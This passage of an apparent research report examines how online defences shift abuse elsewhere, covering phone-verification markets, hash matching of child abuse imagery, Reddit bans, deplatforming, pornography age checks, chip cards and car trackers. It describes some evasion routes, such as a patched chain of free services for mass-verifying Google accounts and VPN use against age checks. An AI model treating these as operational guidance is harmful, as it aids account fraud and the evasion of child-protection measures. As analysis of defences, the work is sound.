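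Stock figures don't show whether there has been a new defence or a rush of buyers, because either would reduce the number of verifications on offer. Sales data would help, because a defence should reduce the number sold and higher demand should increase it, but the index doesn't record sales.

Sellers also spread the cost of a SIM card over many platforms. Dek says that they recover it on verifications in high demand, such as those for Facebook and Telegram, and then profit from a long list of less popular services. A small platform's verifications may therefore be cheap because buyers of the popular ones have already covered the cost of the card, regardless of the small platform's defences. A finished account can also sell for less than the usual price of a verification. Instagram accounts sold for 0.8 euro cents, while an Instagram verification averaged 10 US cents. Wholesalers may keep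 their costs down by using numbers from the cheapest countries, reusing each number for several accounts, or registering some accounts by email.

Payments to the sellers give some idea of demand. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced StratCom's ten cryptocurrency payments and followed four of them to the sellers' wallets. One seller, apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in 681 payments since September 2023, and another with a UK label had received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments. These are minimum figures, because a seller can use many wallets. The first seller's traffic was very high in 2024, when many countries held elections, and fell sharply afterwards. Most of the accounts' other activity promoted cryptocurrency schemes and commercial products, so the decline may have had several causes. Some customers may have legitimate reasons to buy verifications. SMSPVA,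 one of the sellers in the index, told Reuters that its customers include software testers, marketers and people who want to protect their personal data.

### Following one platform through a known change

Prices are more informative when researchers follow a single platform and know when its defences changed. Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) did this at Google in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, buying 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and examining a random sample of 300,000 others. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues' presentation of the work, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, explains how prices moved.

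The price of the cheaper Google accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent partway through the study. The researchers found that sellers had discovered how to verify accounts through a chain of free services. A free texting service gave a new phone number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. Each number could claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, and each forwarding number could verify five Google accounts, so one solved CAPTCHA could yield 25 accounts. Between October and January, this method accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled.

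In January, Google blocked the numbers available by solving a CAPTCHA and allowed only one account for each of the other internet phone numbers it knew of. It also applied this limit to numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers. Prices then returned to their earlier level. In April, the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts. Only 12 percent used numbers from the carrier behind the free services, down from 80 percent, and some used numbers from internet phone services the researchers had not seen before.

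Here the price correctly indicated that a defence had failed and later that the repair had worked. A change in demand could also explain the price, but demand would have had to fall and recover on the same dates as the loophole opened and closed. The repair was limited because sellers were already moving to other carriers. The price alone would not have shown this, and the researchers learned it only by buying accounts and checking their phone numbers.

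Researchers could repeat the test in the United Kingdom with the Cambridge index. In April 2025 the country became the first in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that produce verifications in bulk. The Cambridge researchers say the index can track the law's effects once it is in force. If the routing explanation is right, a British number for WhatsApp or Telegram should become more expensive, while the cost of reaching British users through fake Facebook accounts should hardly change.

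## Company disclosures on matching known abusive images

Hash matching compares uploads with a list of fingerprints of known abusive files. It is much older than Content Credentials or AI watermarks. Microsoft and Dartmouth University developed the best-known tool, PhotoDNA, in 2009. Outsiders can't test hash matching the way they test AI labels or fake accounts, because uploading an abusive image would be a crime. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the companies, which disclose the most when a regulator compels them.

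US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it but does not require them to scan for it, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of disclosures by 15 technology companies and two nonprofits.

### How many companies use it

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives these reports and keeps a list of fingerprints of confirmed abuse material. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies had registered to make reports by the end of 2025, and just over 300 made any that year. By then, 78 had chosen to receive the list, which held more than 12.1 million fingerprints.

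The 78 companies are less than 4 percent of those registered, but that share understates adoption. Some registered companies may host few images, and others get fingerprints from other sources, such as the UK's Internet Watch Foundation or the child-safety nonprofit Thorn.

Adoption is much higher among members of the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety. In the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*, 37 of the 57 members that answered a survey used PhotoDNA, 21 used Thorn's tool, and some used both. Thirteen had no way of matching videos, down from 17 a year earlier, even though the group had gained 13 members. Companies that join such a group probably care more about the problem than other companies, so the survey is a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

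### What companies disclosed service by service

A company can count as an adopter even if it matches files against known abusive images in only one of its products. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has the power to ask about each product. In July 2024 it ordered Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp to report every six months for two years.

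eSafety's *The first regular report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2025) covers the second half of 2024. All eight companies matched known images somewhere, but Apple and Discord did not match videos, apart from the first frame of animated GIFs on Discord. The table compares the main gaps with the changes in eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2* and eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*, which together cover 2025.

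| Service | What the company did not match in late 2024 | Change reported for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft OneDrive | Stored images and videos that users had not shared | Extended matching to stored files |
| Microsoft Outlook | Images in mail sent from outside North America, and all videos | Extended image matching to mail sent worldwide |
| Discord | Videos | Began a limited form of video matching |
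| Gmail and Google Chat | Videos | Began video matching |
| Apple iCloud storage | Images and videos | None listed |
| Apple iCloud email | Videos | None listed |
| Apple iMessage and Google Messages (both end-to-end encrypted) | Images and videos | None listed |

Most of these gaps existed even though the technology to close them was available. Google was matching videos on YouTube and Drive but not in Gmail. Microsoft had helped invent PhotoDNA, yet in 2022 it confirmed that it did not look for abuse material stored in OneDrive, according to eSafety's *World-first report shows leading tech companies are not doing enough*. Apple said the same about iCloud that year.

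eSafety credits its regular reports with keeping pressure on the companies. The timing fits, since Microsoft, Google and Discord all closed gaps that the regulator had already made public. But Apple faced the same scrutiny without adding matching to iCloud storage, and there is no comparison group of similar companies that received no notices.

Some improvements may also apply only in certain countries. Apple began checking incoming iCloud email in December 2024, but only in Australia. Microsoft had planned to start matching stored OneDrive files in "limited jurisdictions including Australia".

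Companies that match files against lists of known abusive images can differ in how often they update those lists. Discord used to update its lists once a year and now does so daily. Meta updated its lists from outside sources at least every hour, while Google took in NCMEC's video fingerprints only once during the first reporting period. A service with an old list will miss any file that analysts have confirmed as abusive since the last update.

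The companies also told eSafety what share of the abuse material they found was detected by their own tools rather than reported by users. The share was 96 percent on Facebook, 60 percent on Discord and 31 percent on WhatsApp. It rounded to 100 percent on OneDrive, at a time when Microsoft did not check stored files. The percentage covers only material that somebody found, so a service can reach 100 percent while missing most of the abuse material it holds.

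These answers come from the companies themselves, and some are missing. Apple, for instance, had not tracked how it found abuse material. This series does not cover TikTok and Telegram, although eSafety has sent both separate notices. According to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations*, the regulator has now also sent notices to the gaming services Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam.

### Why a low count can mean little looking

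NCMEC publishes the number of reports it receives from each company. Suppose one service receives 10,000 abusive uploads a year and checks 5 percent of them, while another receives 500 and checks them all. If matching never failed, each would report 500, although the first received 20 times as many abusive uploads.

Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline in 2023 and Amazon Photos made 25,497, according to NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024). iCloud almost certainly holds far more people's pictures than Amazon Photos does, but Amazon compares uploaded photos with known abuse images and Apple did not. Apple's low count is therefore weak evidence that iCloud holds little abuse material. Airbnb's 31 reports may well reflect how little of this material its users upload, but the count alone isn't enough to confirm that.

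High counts are also hard to interpret. Eight companies made 81 percent of all reports in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). Most of the reports in 2024 came from Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Meta has billions of users and matches files across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, so its total reflects both its size and how widely it uses matching. NCMEC warns in *Data Insights* that its figures show only the level of reporting, not how common the crimes are.

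The number of CyberTipline reports can change without any change in abuse. It fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* links the fall to Meta's adoption of end-to-end encryption and to "bundling", in which a company combines related reports into one.

The total then rose to 21.3 million in 2025, but this included about 1.1 million reports that Amazon made after scanning public web data intended for training its AI models. Human reviewers at Amazon found that 99.6 percent of the flagged files were false alarms, and the company withdrew 1,093,671 reports. Without those, the 2025 total is about 20.3 million, slightly below the 2024 figure.

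### Lists that companies share

Besides its list of confirmed abuse material, NCMEC runs Take It Down, which lets people create a fingerprint of a sexual image taken of them before they turned 18. Participating platforms receive the fingerprint, not the picture, and can block the image before anyone posts it. StopNCII, run by the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, does the same for adults.

Take It Down received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos in 2025, up from about 83,000 submissions in 2024. These figures measure demand for the service, but not how many uploads the platforms blocked.

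| Shared system | Participants in the eSafety reports | Not members in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down | Meta and Snap, joined by Google in 2025 | Apple, WhatsApp |
| StopNCII | Discord, Meta, Microsoft and Snap, joined by Google in 2025 | Apple, WhatsApp |
| Lantern | Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft (Xbox only) and Snap | Apple, WhatsApp |

Membership does not show how much a company uses a list. In late 2024, Snap checked public Stories against StopNCII's list but did not use it for private chats. WhatsApp belonged to none of these programmes, yet it used fingerprints from NCMEC and from its parent company, Meta. A platform that does not take part matters a great deal for intimate images, because one public copy can do the full harm.

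The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, maintains a shared list for matching terrorist material. Telegram told eSafety that it checked for terrorist images and videos it had previously removed but did not use outside lists such as GIFCT's. A video that another platform had identified could therefore circulate on Telegram until Telegram found it itself. Google matched only exact copies of terrorist material on YouTube, although Meta had counted more than 800 versions of the Christchurch attack video within days of the shooting.

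### Lantern and the exchange of signals

Fingerprints identify files but not the people who share them. The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme lets companies exchange "signals", which can be email addresses, usernames, web addresses or keywords as well as fingerprints. Each recipient checks for matches on its own service and decides what to do.

In one case, the police asked Meta for information about a man who was sharing abuse material. Meta investigated and shared signals through Lantern. The payments company Block used them to find 18 linked accounts on Cash App, and Microsoft found several on Xbox. Neither company could have seen the activity on Meta's services. Police later made multiple arrests in the wider investigation.

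The annual totals are less clear. The 2024 figures come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* and *Lantern 2024 Transparency Report*, and the 2025 figures come from its *Lantern 2025 transparency report*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participating companies | 26 | 31 |
| New signals | Nearly 300,000 | Nearly 1 million |
| Accounts acted on | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
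| Pieces of content removed or acted on | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Lantern's signals more than tripled, but action against accounts fell by 69 percent and action against web addresses by 80 percent. The published totals do not show why. One large batch of web addresses could have inflated the 2024 figure, or many of the new signals may have matched nothing on other services. Either way, the number of signals is a poor measure of what Lantern achieves.

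Companies have become more active in Lantern. Only 23 of the 31 companies met the programme's engagement criteria in 2025, but that was nearly double the number in 2024. Google was a member in late 2024 but did not send or use any signals. It began using them in the first half of 2025 and contributed more in the second half.

### What sharing does for small services

A small service can't build a list of millions of confirmed abuse images, since it would need analysts to view the material and cases to draw from. With a shared list, it only needs to check images against it. The Tech Coalition's free programme for non-members, Pathways, has helped 41 companies obtain PhotoDNA licences, though companies with a licence may not be using the tool.

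Sharing also solves some problems that large companies could not solve alone. Meta and Google used different kinds of video fingerprint, so neither could match videos against NCMEC's entire video list. A joint project has converted more than 784,000 videos into compatible formats.

People still have work to do after a tool finds a match. Wizz, an app where young people meet strangers, introduced detection tools and began reporting to NCMEC through a Pathways pilot, then joined the Tech Coalition in 2025. But NCMEC lists it among 12 companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. The list also includes Zoom and Amazon's AI division, so large companies have this problem too.

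The consultancy BSR warned in a human rights assessment of Lantern that companies need dedicated staff to use the program's signals properly. It also noted that offenders may move to smaller platforms with weaker moderation. The shared signals can protect these platforms if they join, but offenders may still move to those that stay out.

### Errors and privacy

eSafety cites an error rate for PhotoDNA of about one in 50 billion. Amazon's million false alarms show that this figure doesn't apply to every scan. Amazon says it checked "billions" of items. If it checked five billion, it wrongly flagged about one item in 4,600. The scan would then have cleared 99.98 percent of harmless files and still been wrong about 99.6 percent of the files it flagged, because real abuse images were so rare.

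Human review can catch matching errors, but its timing matters. Amazon Photos has people verify matches, while Amazon's AI division reported matches first and reviewed them later. Errors can also enter through the list of known fingerprints, so NCMEC conducts at least three reviews before each addition, and Google checks fingerprints that it has not previously reviewed.

Sharing information about people is riskier than sharing fingerprints of confirmed files. BSR points out that signals lose context as they pass between companies, and that a wrongly accused person could be shut out of several services at once. To guard against this, Lantern expects each company to review a signal by hand and find a breach of its own rules before acting, according to BSR. That safeguard depends on companies having enough staff to do the reviews.

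Governments might also try to gather information through the exchange. According to BSR, Lantern's participants agree to refuse direct contributions from governments, challenge government attempts to gain access, and disclose any such attempt within 14 days. But police can still send a legal request to an individual member, which may hold signals from many other members.

### Encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company that carries it can't compare attached pictures with a list of known abusive images on its servers. The company could run the comparison on the user's phone, but the same software could check for political images if someone changed the list. Supporters of encryption fear that governments would demand such changes.

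Apple instead uses a feature that checks pictures for nudity on the device, blurs those that contain it and offers help. It is on by default for users whose accounts show they are under 18. This can protect a child who receives an unwanted picture, but it does not notify Apple or stop two adults from willingly exchanging abuse images. User reporting does not help in that case either, because neither adult will report the other. Google received no reports of child sexual abuse from Google Messages users anywhere in the world in the second half of 2025, although eSafety also criticised its reporting form as long and complicated.

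eSafety accepts that encryption makes detection harder but argues that companies can still check the parts of a service that are not encrypted and look for suspicious behaviour. WhatsApp, for example, matches profile pictures, group pictures and posts in its public channels. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove end-to-end encryption from Instagram's private messages that May. This would let the company check those messages for known images, at the cost of privacy for all the people who send them. Users could still send the same files through WhatsApp, which Meta also owns.

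## Before-and-after studies of where users and offenders went

Instagram users who lose encrypted messages can switch to WhatsApp, but nobody can tell in advance how many will. Researchers measure such moves by comparing activity before and after a company or government introduces a defence. The most useful result is the displacement share, the part of the lost activity that turns up somewhere else:

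displacement share = increase elsewhere ÷ decrease at the defended place

To calculate this share, a researcher has to observe both the place people left and the places they might go, and estimate what would have happened without the defence. Few studies do both. The best evidence comes from defences older than watermarks and Content Credentials: bans on online communities, age checks on pornography sites, payment cards with chips, and tracking devices in cars.

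### Two communities that left Reddit

Reddit consists of thousands of forums run by its users. In November 2017 the company banned r/Incels, a forum for self-described involuntary celibates with strongly anti-feminist views. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The leaders of each forum set up a separate website, either before or soon after Reddit acted, and directed members to it.

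Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, compared activity in two communities, The_Donald and Incels, on Reddit in the 120 days before each moved and on its new website in the 120 days after. They fitted a trend line to the daily figures on each side of the move and measured the gap between the lines at the move. Daily posts dropped by 55 percent for The_Donald and 73 percent for Incels.

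Those figures describe only the initial drop. The totals for the whole periods look quite different:

| | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments on Reddit, 120 days before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts and comments on the new site, 120 days after | 2.67 million (−10%) | 411,000 (+15%) |
| People who posted on Reddit | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People who posted on the new site | 38,510 (−52%) | 2,270 (−87%) |

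Posting recovered after the initial drop. On the Incels website, the fitted trend passed the old Reddit average after about ten weeks, although the forum had been growing and might have kept growing if it had stayed on Reddit. The killing of George Floyd on May 25, 2020, and the protests that followed drove much of the recovery on The_Donald's site. When the researchers left out the later weeks, the upward trend disappeared. The totals may also include some days with spam or missing data that the researchers excluded from their trend lines.

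A much smaller group was therefore writing almost as much in total as the larger one had, or more. Most of those who moved had been heavy posters. The_Donald users whose names appear on both sites had averaged 127 posts on Reddit, compared with 37 for all the forum's posters. They typically posted about 40 percent less after the move.

The usernames also put limits on how many people moved. For The_Donald, 8,651 names appear on both the old forum and the new site, which gives a lower limit of 11 percent of the old forum's posters. Counting everyone who posted on the new site, including newcomers, gives an upper limit of 48 percent. The same limits for Incels are 2 and 13 percent. The displacement share for The_Donald was about 90 percent measured by posts but less than half measured by people.

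Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured toxicity with software that estimates how rude or disrespectful a text is. Among The_Donald users they could match who had posted something toxic both before and after the move, the share of toxic posts rose by about 32 percent. The change for Incels was too small to distinguish from chance. If the 32 percent rise held for the whole The_Donald community, the new site would have carried more toxic posts than the old forum, even with about half as many people taking part.

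The comparison's main weakness is that it follows each community to only one destination. After Reddit banned r/Incels, for example, an older forum called r/Braincels reportedly became popular on Reddit itself. The study also has no similar forum that Reddit left alone, so the effect of the ban is hard to separate from outside events.

### Voat after Reddit's bans

Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, studied several other bans by counting posts and comments in the matching communities on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, for 90 days before and after each one.

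| Banned Reddit forum | Voat activity before | Voat activity after |
|---|---|---|
| FatPeopleHate (2015) | 180 | 46,750 |
| GreatAwakening (2018) | 3,727 | 36,051 |
| CringeAnarchy (2019) | 369 | 2,048 |

Displacement clearly happened, but these counts can't show what share of users or activity moved, because Ahmed did not measure how much activity Reddit lost or match users between the sites. Activity related to CringeAnarchy had also started rising on Voat just before the ban, so some users may have moved because they expected it or for another reason.

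Ahmed's main result is that the percentage of posts that mention moving can be a misleading measure of migration. Researchers can search posts for talk of moving, such as references to "Reddit refugees". In the FatPeopleHate community on Voat, such talk fell from 3.8 percent of posts before the ban to 0.6 percent afterwards, but the number of these posts rose from about 7 to about 260 because the total had grown so much. A researcher who looked only at the percentage would conclude that the ban had reduced migration.

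### Reddit's mass ban of 2020

In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 forums at once. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) compared the comments that 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular banned forums made elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban.

After Reddit banned the forums, 15.6 percent of the users studied left the site, meaning that they posted no comments in the next seven months. Those who stayed became 6.6 percent less toxic on average, although 5 percent of users increased their toxicity by more than 70 percent. In 14 of the 15 forums, the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. The group's comments outside the banned forums fell by about a third, from 8.2 million to 5.6 million.

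Reddit benefited because its most hostile users were more likely to leave and the rest behaved slightly better. Cima and colleagues did not follow the leavers to other sites, so the displacement share could be anything from zero to 100 percent, and the benefit to the wider internet is unknown.

The study also lacks a comparison group of similar Reddit users whom the ban did not affect. Some users stop posting in any seven-month period. If 10 percent of these users would have stopped anyway, the ban would account for only 5.6 of the 15.6 percentage points. The researchers chose people who had posted every month from December to March, so some later decline was likely even without a ban.

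### Attention to banned influencers

A measure not tied to any platform can be used without knowing where users went. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, used Google searches and Wikipedia page views to track 101 influencers through 165 bans. If a banned influencer's fans had followed them to another network, interest in the person should have stayed about the same.

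Twelve months after a ban, Google searches for the influencer had fallen by an estimated 63 percent and Wikipedia views by 43 percent. The comparison group was influencers whom platforms banned later, which helps to rule out a general decline in interest in such people. Both temporary and permanent bans reduced attention.

The main weakness of this evidence is that platforms often ban people at the height of a controversy, after which interest in them might have faded anyway. A comparison with people whose controversies came later would not fully correct for this. Search data may also miss the most loyal followers, who can subscribe to a Telegram channel once and never need to search for the person again. The results are good evidence that bans reduce an influencer's reach among the general public, but weaker evidence about committed supporters.

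### Hostility after a ban

In *Banned* (2021), a draft paper, Columbia University political scientist Tamar Mitts identified 30,444 people with accounts on both Twitter and Gab, a network popular with the American far right that does almost no moderation. Twitter suspended 2,200 of them between September 2020 and February 2021. Only 745 of those, about a third, posted on Gab during the study, although all of them already had accounts there.

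Those who did post became more hateful. Their average score on Mitts's index of hate speech was 17 percent higher in the 90 days after suspension than before. But hate speech on Gab was rising generally at the time, so she also compared them with Gab users whom Twitter had not suspended:

| Comparison | Extra rise after 30 days | Extra rise after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| All unsuspended users | About 10% | About 6%, not statistically significant |
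| Unsuspended users with similar earlier posts | About 17% | About 11%, weakly significant |

Mitts treats the exact date of a suspension as arbitrary because Twitter enforced its rules unevenly. This assumption is reasonable for an ordinary day but less convincing for the two largest waves of suspensions, when Twitter acted against the QAnon conspiracy movement and then against accounts linked to the attack on the US Capitol. The people it suspended in those weeks were probably the ones most stirred up by the same events.

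Moving to a like-minded network can also reduce abuse of other people. Mekacher and colleagues (2023), in *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, studied users who moved from Twitter to Gettr, another alternative network. People active on both were more toxic on Twitter, where they could argue with political opponents. The two results are compatible, since a user may express more hatred among friends but have fewer opponents to insult.

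Some of the harm returns to the platform that imposed the ban. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (Russo et al., 2022) compared Reddit users who joined a fringe site after their community moved there with similar users who stayed only on Reddit. Before the ban, the two groups behaved alike. Afterwards, those who used both sites behaved worse on Reddit, and the effect grew with the share of their posts made on the fringe site. These users chose to join the fringe site, however, so anger about the ban could explain both their joining and their worse behaviour.

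### How extremist groups choose platforms

Mitts's 2025 book, *Safe Havens for Hate*, covers 114 militant and hate organisations on 67 platforms. According to *Whack-a-Mole No More*, a review by Olaizola Rosenblat (2025), Mitts found that groups look for a platform that will tolerate their material and still give them a large audience, rather than simply moving to the one with the fewest rules. The attacker in the three-platform illustration similarly chose the platform where it kept the most reach despite the defences.

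In an interview with Wang (2025), *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, Mitts also said that extremist groups organise on small, lightly moderated platforms while posting milder material on Facebook, X or YouTube to reach a wider public. A study that counts only rule-breaking posts on a large platform would record the milder material as an improvement.

Mitts also found that when several platforms adopt similar rules, groups struggle more to keep official accounts, but supporters continue to spread their material through unofficial ones. Stricter rules on the weakest platforms therefore seem to reduce activity without ending it.

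Her measure of how strictly a platform moderates is the book's main weakness. She counts the kinds of content that each platform's written rules prohibit, but Olaizola Rosenblat points out that enforcement often differs from the rules, and that extremists may respond to the enforcement they experience. The data also leave out WhatsApp and gaming platforms. Some small platforms also remove extremists who move there. *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025) describes how the messaging app TamTam removed more than a dozen white supremacist channels in late 2022 after their users began arriving from Telegram.

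### Age checks in US states

Age checks allow a cleaner test, because some pornography sites introduce them on a known date and others never do. Louisiana began requiring them in January 2023, and more than 20 other US states have followed. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) measured the response through Google searches, which they found closely tracked visits to the sites.

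They used a method called synthetic control. For each state with a law, they combined states without one into a weighted average whose earlier searches closely matched those of the state in question. This average stands in for what would have happened without the law. Three months after the laws passed, they found these differences:

- Searches for the largest site that complied were 51 percent lower.
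- Searches for the largest site that did not comply were 48.1 percent higher.
- Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state or country, were 23.6 percent higher.

The first two percentages have different bases, so they do not show that nearly all the lost searches moved to the non-complying site. If the sites had been equally popular, 94 percent of the lost searches would have reappeared there, but if the non-complying site had been half as popular, only 47 percent would have. Neither figure includes the thousands of smaller sites. Lang and colleagues conclude that total consumption probably fell.

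Age checks may not explain the whole drop. Ford (2025) reports in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* that Pornhub and many other sites blocked all users in many of the affected states instead of checking their ages. A complete block should drive away more people than a check that adults can pass, and it leaves users with only a VPN or another site.

### Age checks in the United Kingdom

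The UK required age checks on pornography sites from July 25, 2025. In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), Ofcom, which enforces the rules, compared estimated traffic to 58 sites, 17 of which had never introduced checks. It found that daily visitors to the sites with checks fell sharply, while average traffic to the others stayed broadly stable. Ten of those 17 grew, by between 8 and 365 percent, but the largest percentage increases were at sites that started with very few visitors. One went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000.

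If most of the lost visitors had gone to those 17 sites, the sites' average traffic should have risen clearly. The missing visitors could have stopped watching pornography, watched it less, or spread out across many other sites. Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit about 20,000 pornography services, so a comparison of 58 could easily miss visitors who spread out this way. Others may have used VPNs, and Similarweb, the company that supplied the traffic estimates, does not always capture VPN use. Ofcom also left out sites that added or removed checks during the period.

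Sources disagree about how far traffic to the largest site fell. The BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* reported Pornhub's claim of a 77 percent drop. The BBC could not verify the figure but noted that Google searches for the site had fallen by almost half. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reported Ofcom's audience figures, which fell 13 percent, from 11.3 million in August 2024 to 9.8 million in August 2025. The two measures may count different things, since someone who opens the site, sees the age check and leaves can appear as a visitor in one but not the other. Pornhub also has a commercial interest in showing that the law helps its non-complying rivals.

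Displacement also changes which sites count as large, so adoption among the leading sites can fall even if no site removes its checks. Soon after the rules took effect, The Washington Post checked 90 of the biggest sites and found 14 without age checks, according to Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* (2025). Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 64 of the top 100 sites had checks and another 10 blocked UK users. The remaining 26 did neither. Ofcom also reports that the number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen steadily since January 2026, because sites without them have become more popular and entered the list.

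Surveys suggest that many adults have used pornography sites both with and without compliant age checks. In a poll published in January 2026, 45 percent of UK pornography users said they had visited sites without compliant checks (Lucy Faithfull Foundation, *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn*, 2026). The question does not show how many already visited those sites before age checks began.

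### What the UK's checks did for children

The rules exist to protect children, but total traffic comes mostly from adults. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) measures children's use directly. Ofcom recorded the websites and apps that 701 children aged 8 to 14 used over 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. The children knew their use was being recorded.

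Of these children, 54 (8 percent) visited a pornography service, and half of those reached only sites with age checks. About 4 percent of all the children visited at least one site without checks and so probably saw pornography. Sixty-five percent of visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests that many children met an age check and moved on. Sites without checks received 1,137 of the 4,062 visits.

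These figures can't show how much exposure the law prevented, because Ofcom changed its methods since an earlier round and advises against comparing the two. Only five children visited pornography services in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of them visited more services than before. One 14-year-old boy had used only Pornhub in the first round, for 26 minutes. In the second he visited 25 services over an hour, spending 25 minutes on one that had no checks.

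A site's check seems to work well at that site while the most determined children keep looking. They may be few, but one child not included in these averages spent almost 16 hours on pornography services in a month, more than half the total for all the children. Some activity may also be missing from the data, because turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone switched off Ofcom's tracker.

Search engines make it easy to find sites without age checks. In May 2026, a third of the first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked UK users. Ofcom found 54 percent on Bing a month later, but cautions against comparing the two figures because the methods differed. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem. Ofcom has also opened investigations covering 88 services, and 73 percent of those services have since added checks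 or blocked UK users. This leaves users with fewer sites to switch to, but new sites cost little to set up.

### Payment cards with chips

British banks and shops replaced signatures and magnetic stripes with chip cards and PINs between 2003 and 2006. The defence covered payments in shops with a chip reader, but not payments by internet or phone, or payments in countries whose machines still read the stripe. APACS, then the trade association for the UK payments industry, published the losses on UK-issued cards each year:

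| Kind of fraud (£ million) | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost, stolen or intercepted cards | 187 | 84 | 64 |
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 99 | 170 |
| Internet, phone and mail-order payments | 151 | 213 | 328 |
| Identity theft | 37 | 32 | 47 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 427 | 610 |
| Part of the total that took place abroad | 93 | 117 | 230 |

The defence worked well where it applied. Thieves could no longer use a stolen card in a British shop without the PIN, and losses from lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell by two-thirds in four years. Counterfeiting fell at first, then rose as criminals copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies abroad.

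The displacement share depends heavily on the years compared. Between 2004 and 2006, losses on physical cards (the first two rows) fell by £135 million, while losses on remote payments rose by £62 million, so at most 46 percent of the reduction had moved there. By 2008, total fraud was higher than before the change, so the same calculation would put the share above 100 percent. Criminals may need several years to learn a new method, and a study that ends before then will overstate how much fraud a defence prevents.

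The APACS figures have no comparison group, and the rapid growth of online shopping is the main alternative explanation for the rise in remote fraud. By APACS's count, UK online spending rose more than tenfold between 2000 and 2008, while fraud on remote payments rose about four and a half times. Remote fraud would therefore have grown even if British shops had kept signatures. The figures support the conclusion that fraud moved to payments without chips, as Böhme and Moore assumed in their model, but not that chip cards caused the whole increase.

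### Hidden trackers in American cars

In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police activate the transmitter and follow its signal. Unlike fraudsters, who could see which payments needed a chip, car thieves cannot tell from the outside whether a car has LoJack.

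A thief in a city where LoJack is on sale knows that some cars have it, but cannot tell which ones. LoJack reached American cities at different times, partly because each state had to approve its use by the police, so Ayres and Levitt could compare theft rates in cities that had it with those in cities that did not yet. Car theft fell sharply after it arrived. They estimated that every three devices installed in a large city prevented about one theft a year, usually of someone else's car. Other crime did not change appreciably, so thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary or robbery in large numbers.

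The main problem is how the company chose cities. If it entered places where theft was unusually high, theft might have fallen back towards normal without the device. Delays in state approval reduce this problem because they made the arrival date depend partly on regulators. Thieves could also have moved to cities without LoJack, which would have raised theft in the comparison cities and made the benefit look larger than it was.

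### Visible protection in Mexico

The same device had a different effect in Mexico, where thieves could work out which cars had it, as Marco Gonzalez-Navarro describes in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013). Ford installed LoJack in every new car of certain models, but only in some states, so a thief who knew about the scheme needed only to check the model and the state.

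Gonzalez-Navarro compared thefts of these models with thefts of other cars, before and after the scheme and between states. The risk of theft fell by 48 percent for protected cars in the states with LoJack, but thefts rose in neighbouring states without it, offsetting 18 percent of the reduction. The company may have chosen the models and states because of expected theft, which could bias the results. The study would also miss thieves who moved further away or turned to another kind of crime.

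Even with visible protection, most of the prevented thefts were not replaced by thefts in neighboring states. A car thief has local contacts and buyers, and working in another state takes time and money. By contrast, someone who wants to watch a video on a different website only needs to open a new tab.

### How much moved and how much vanished

The estimates differ widely, and so does what each of them misses:

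| Defence | Part of the activity that moved | What the estimate misses |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction of The_Donald | About 90% of posts, 11 to 48% of posters | Every destination but one |
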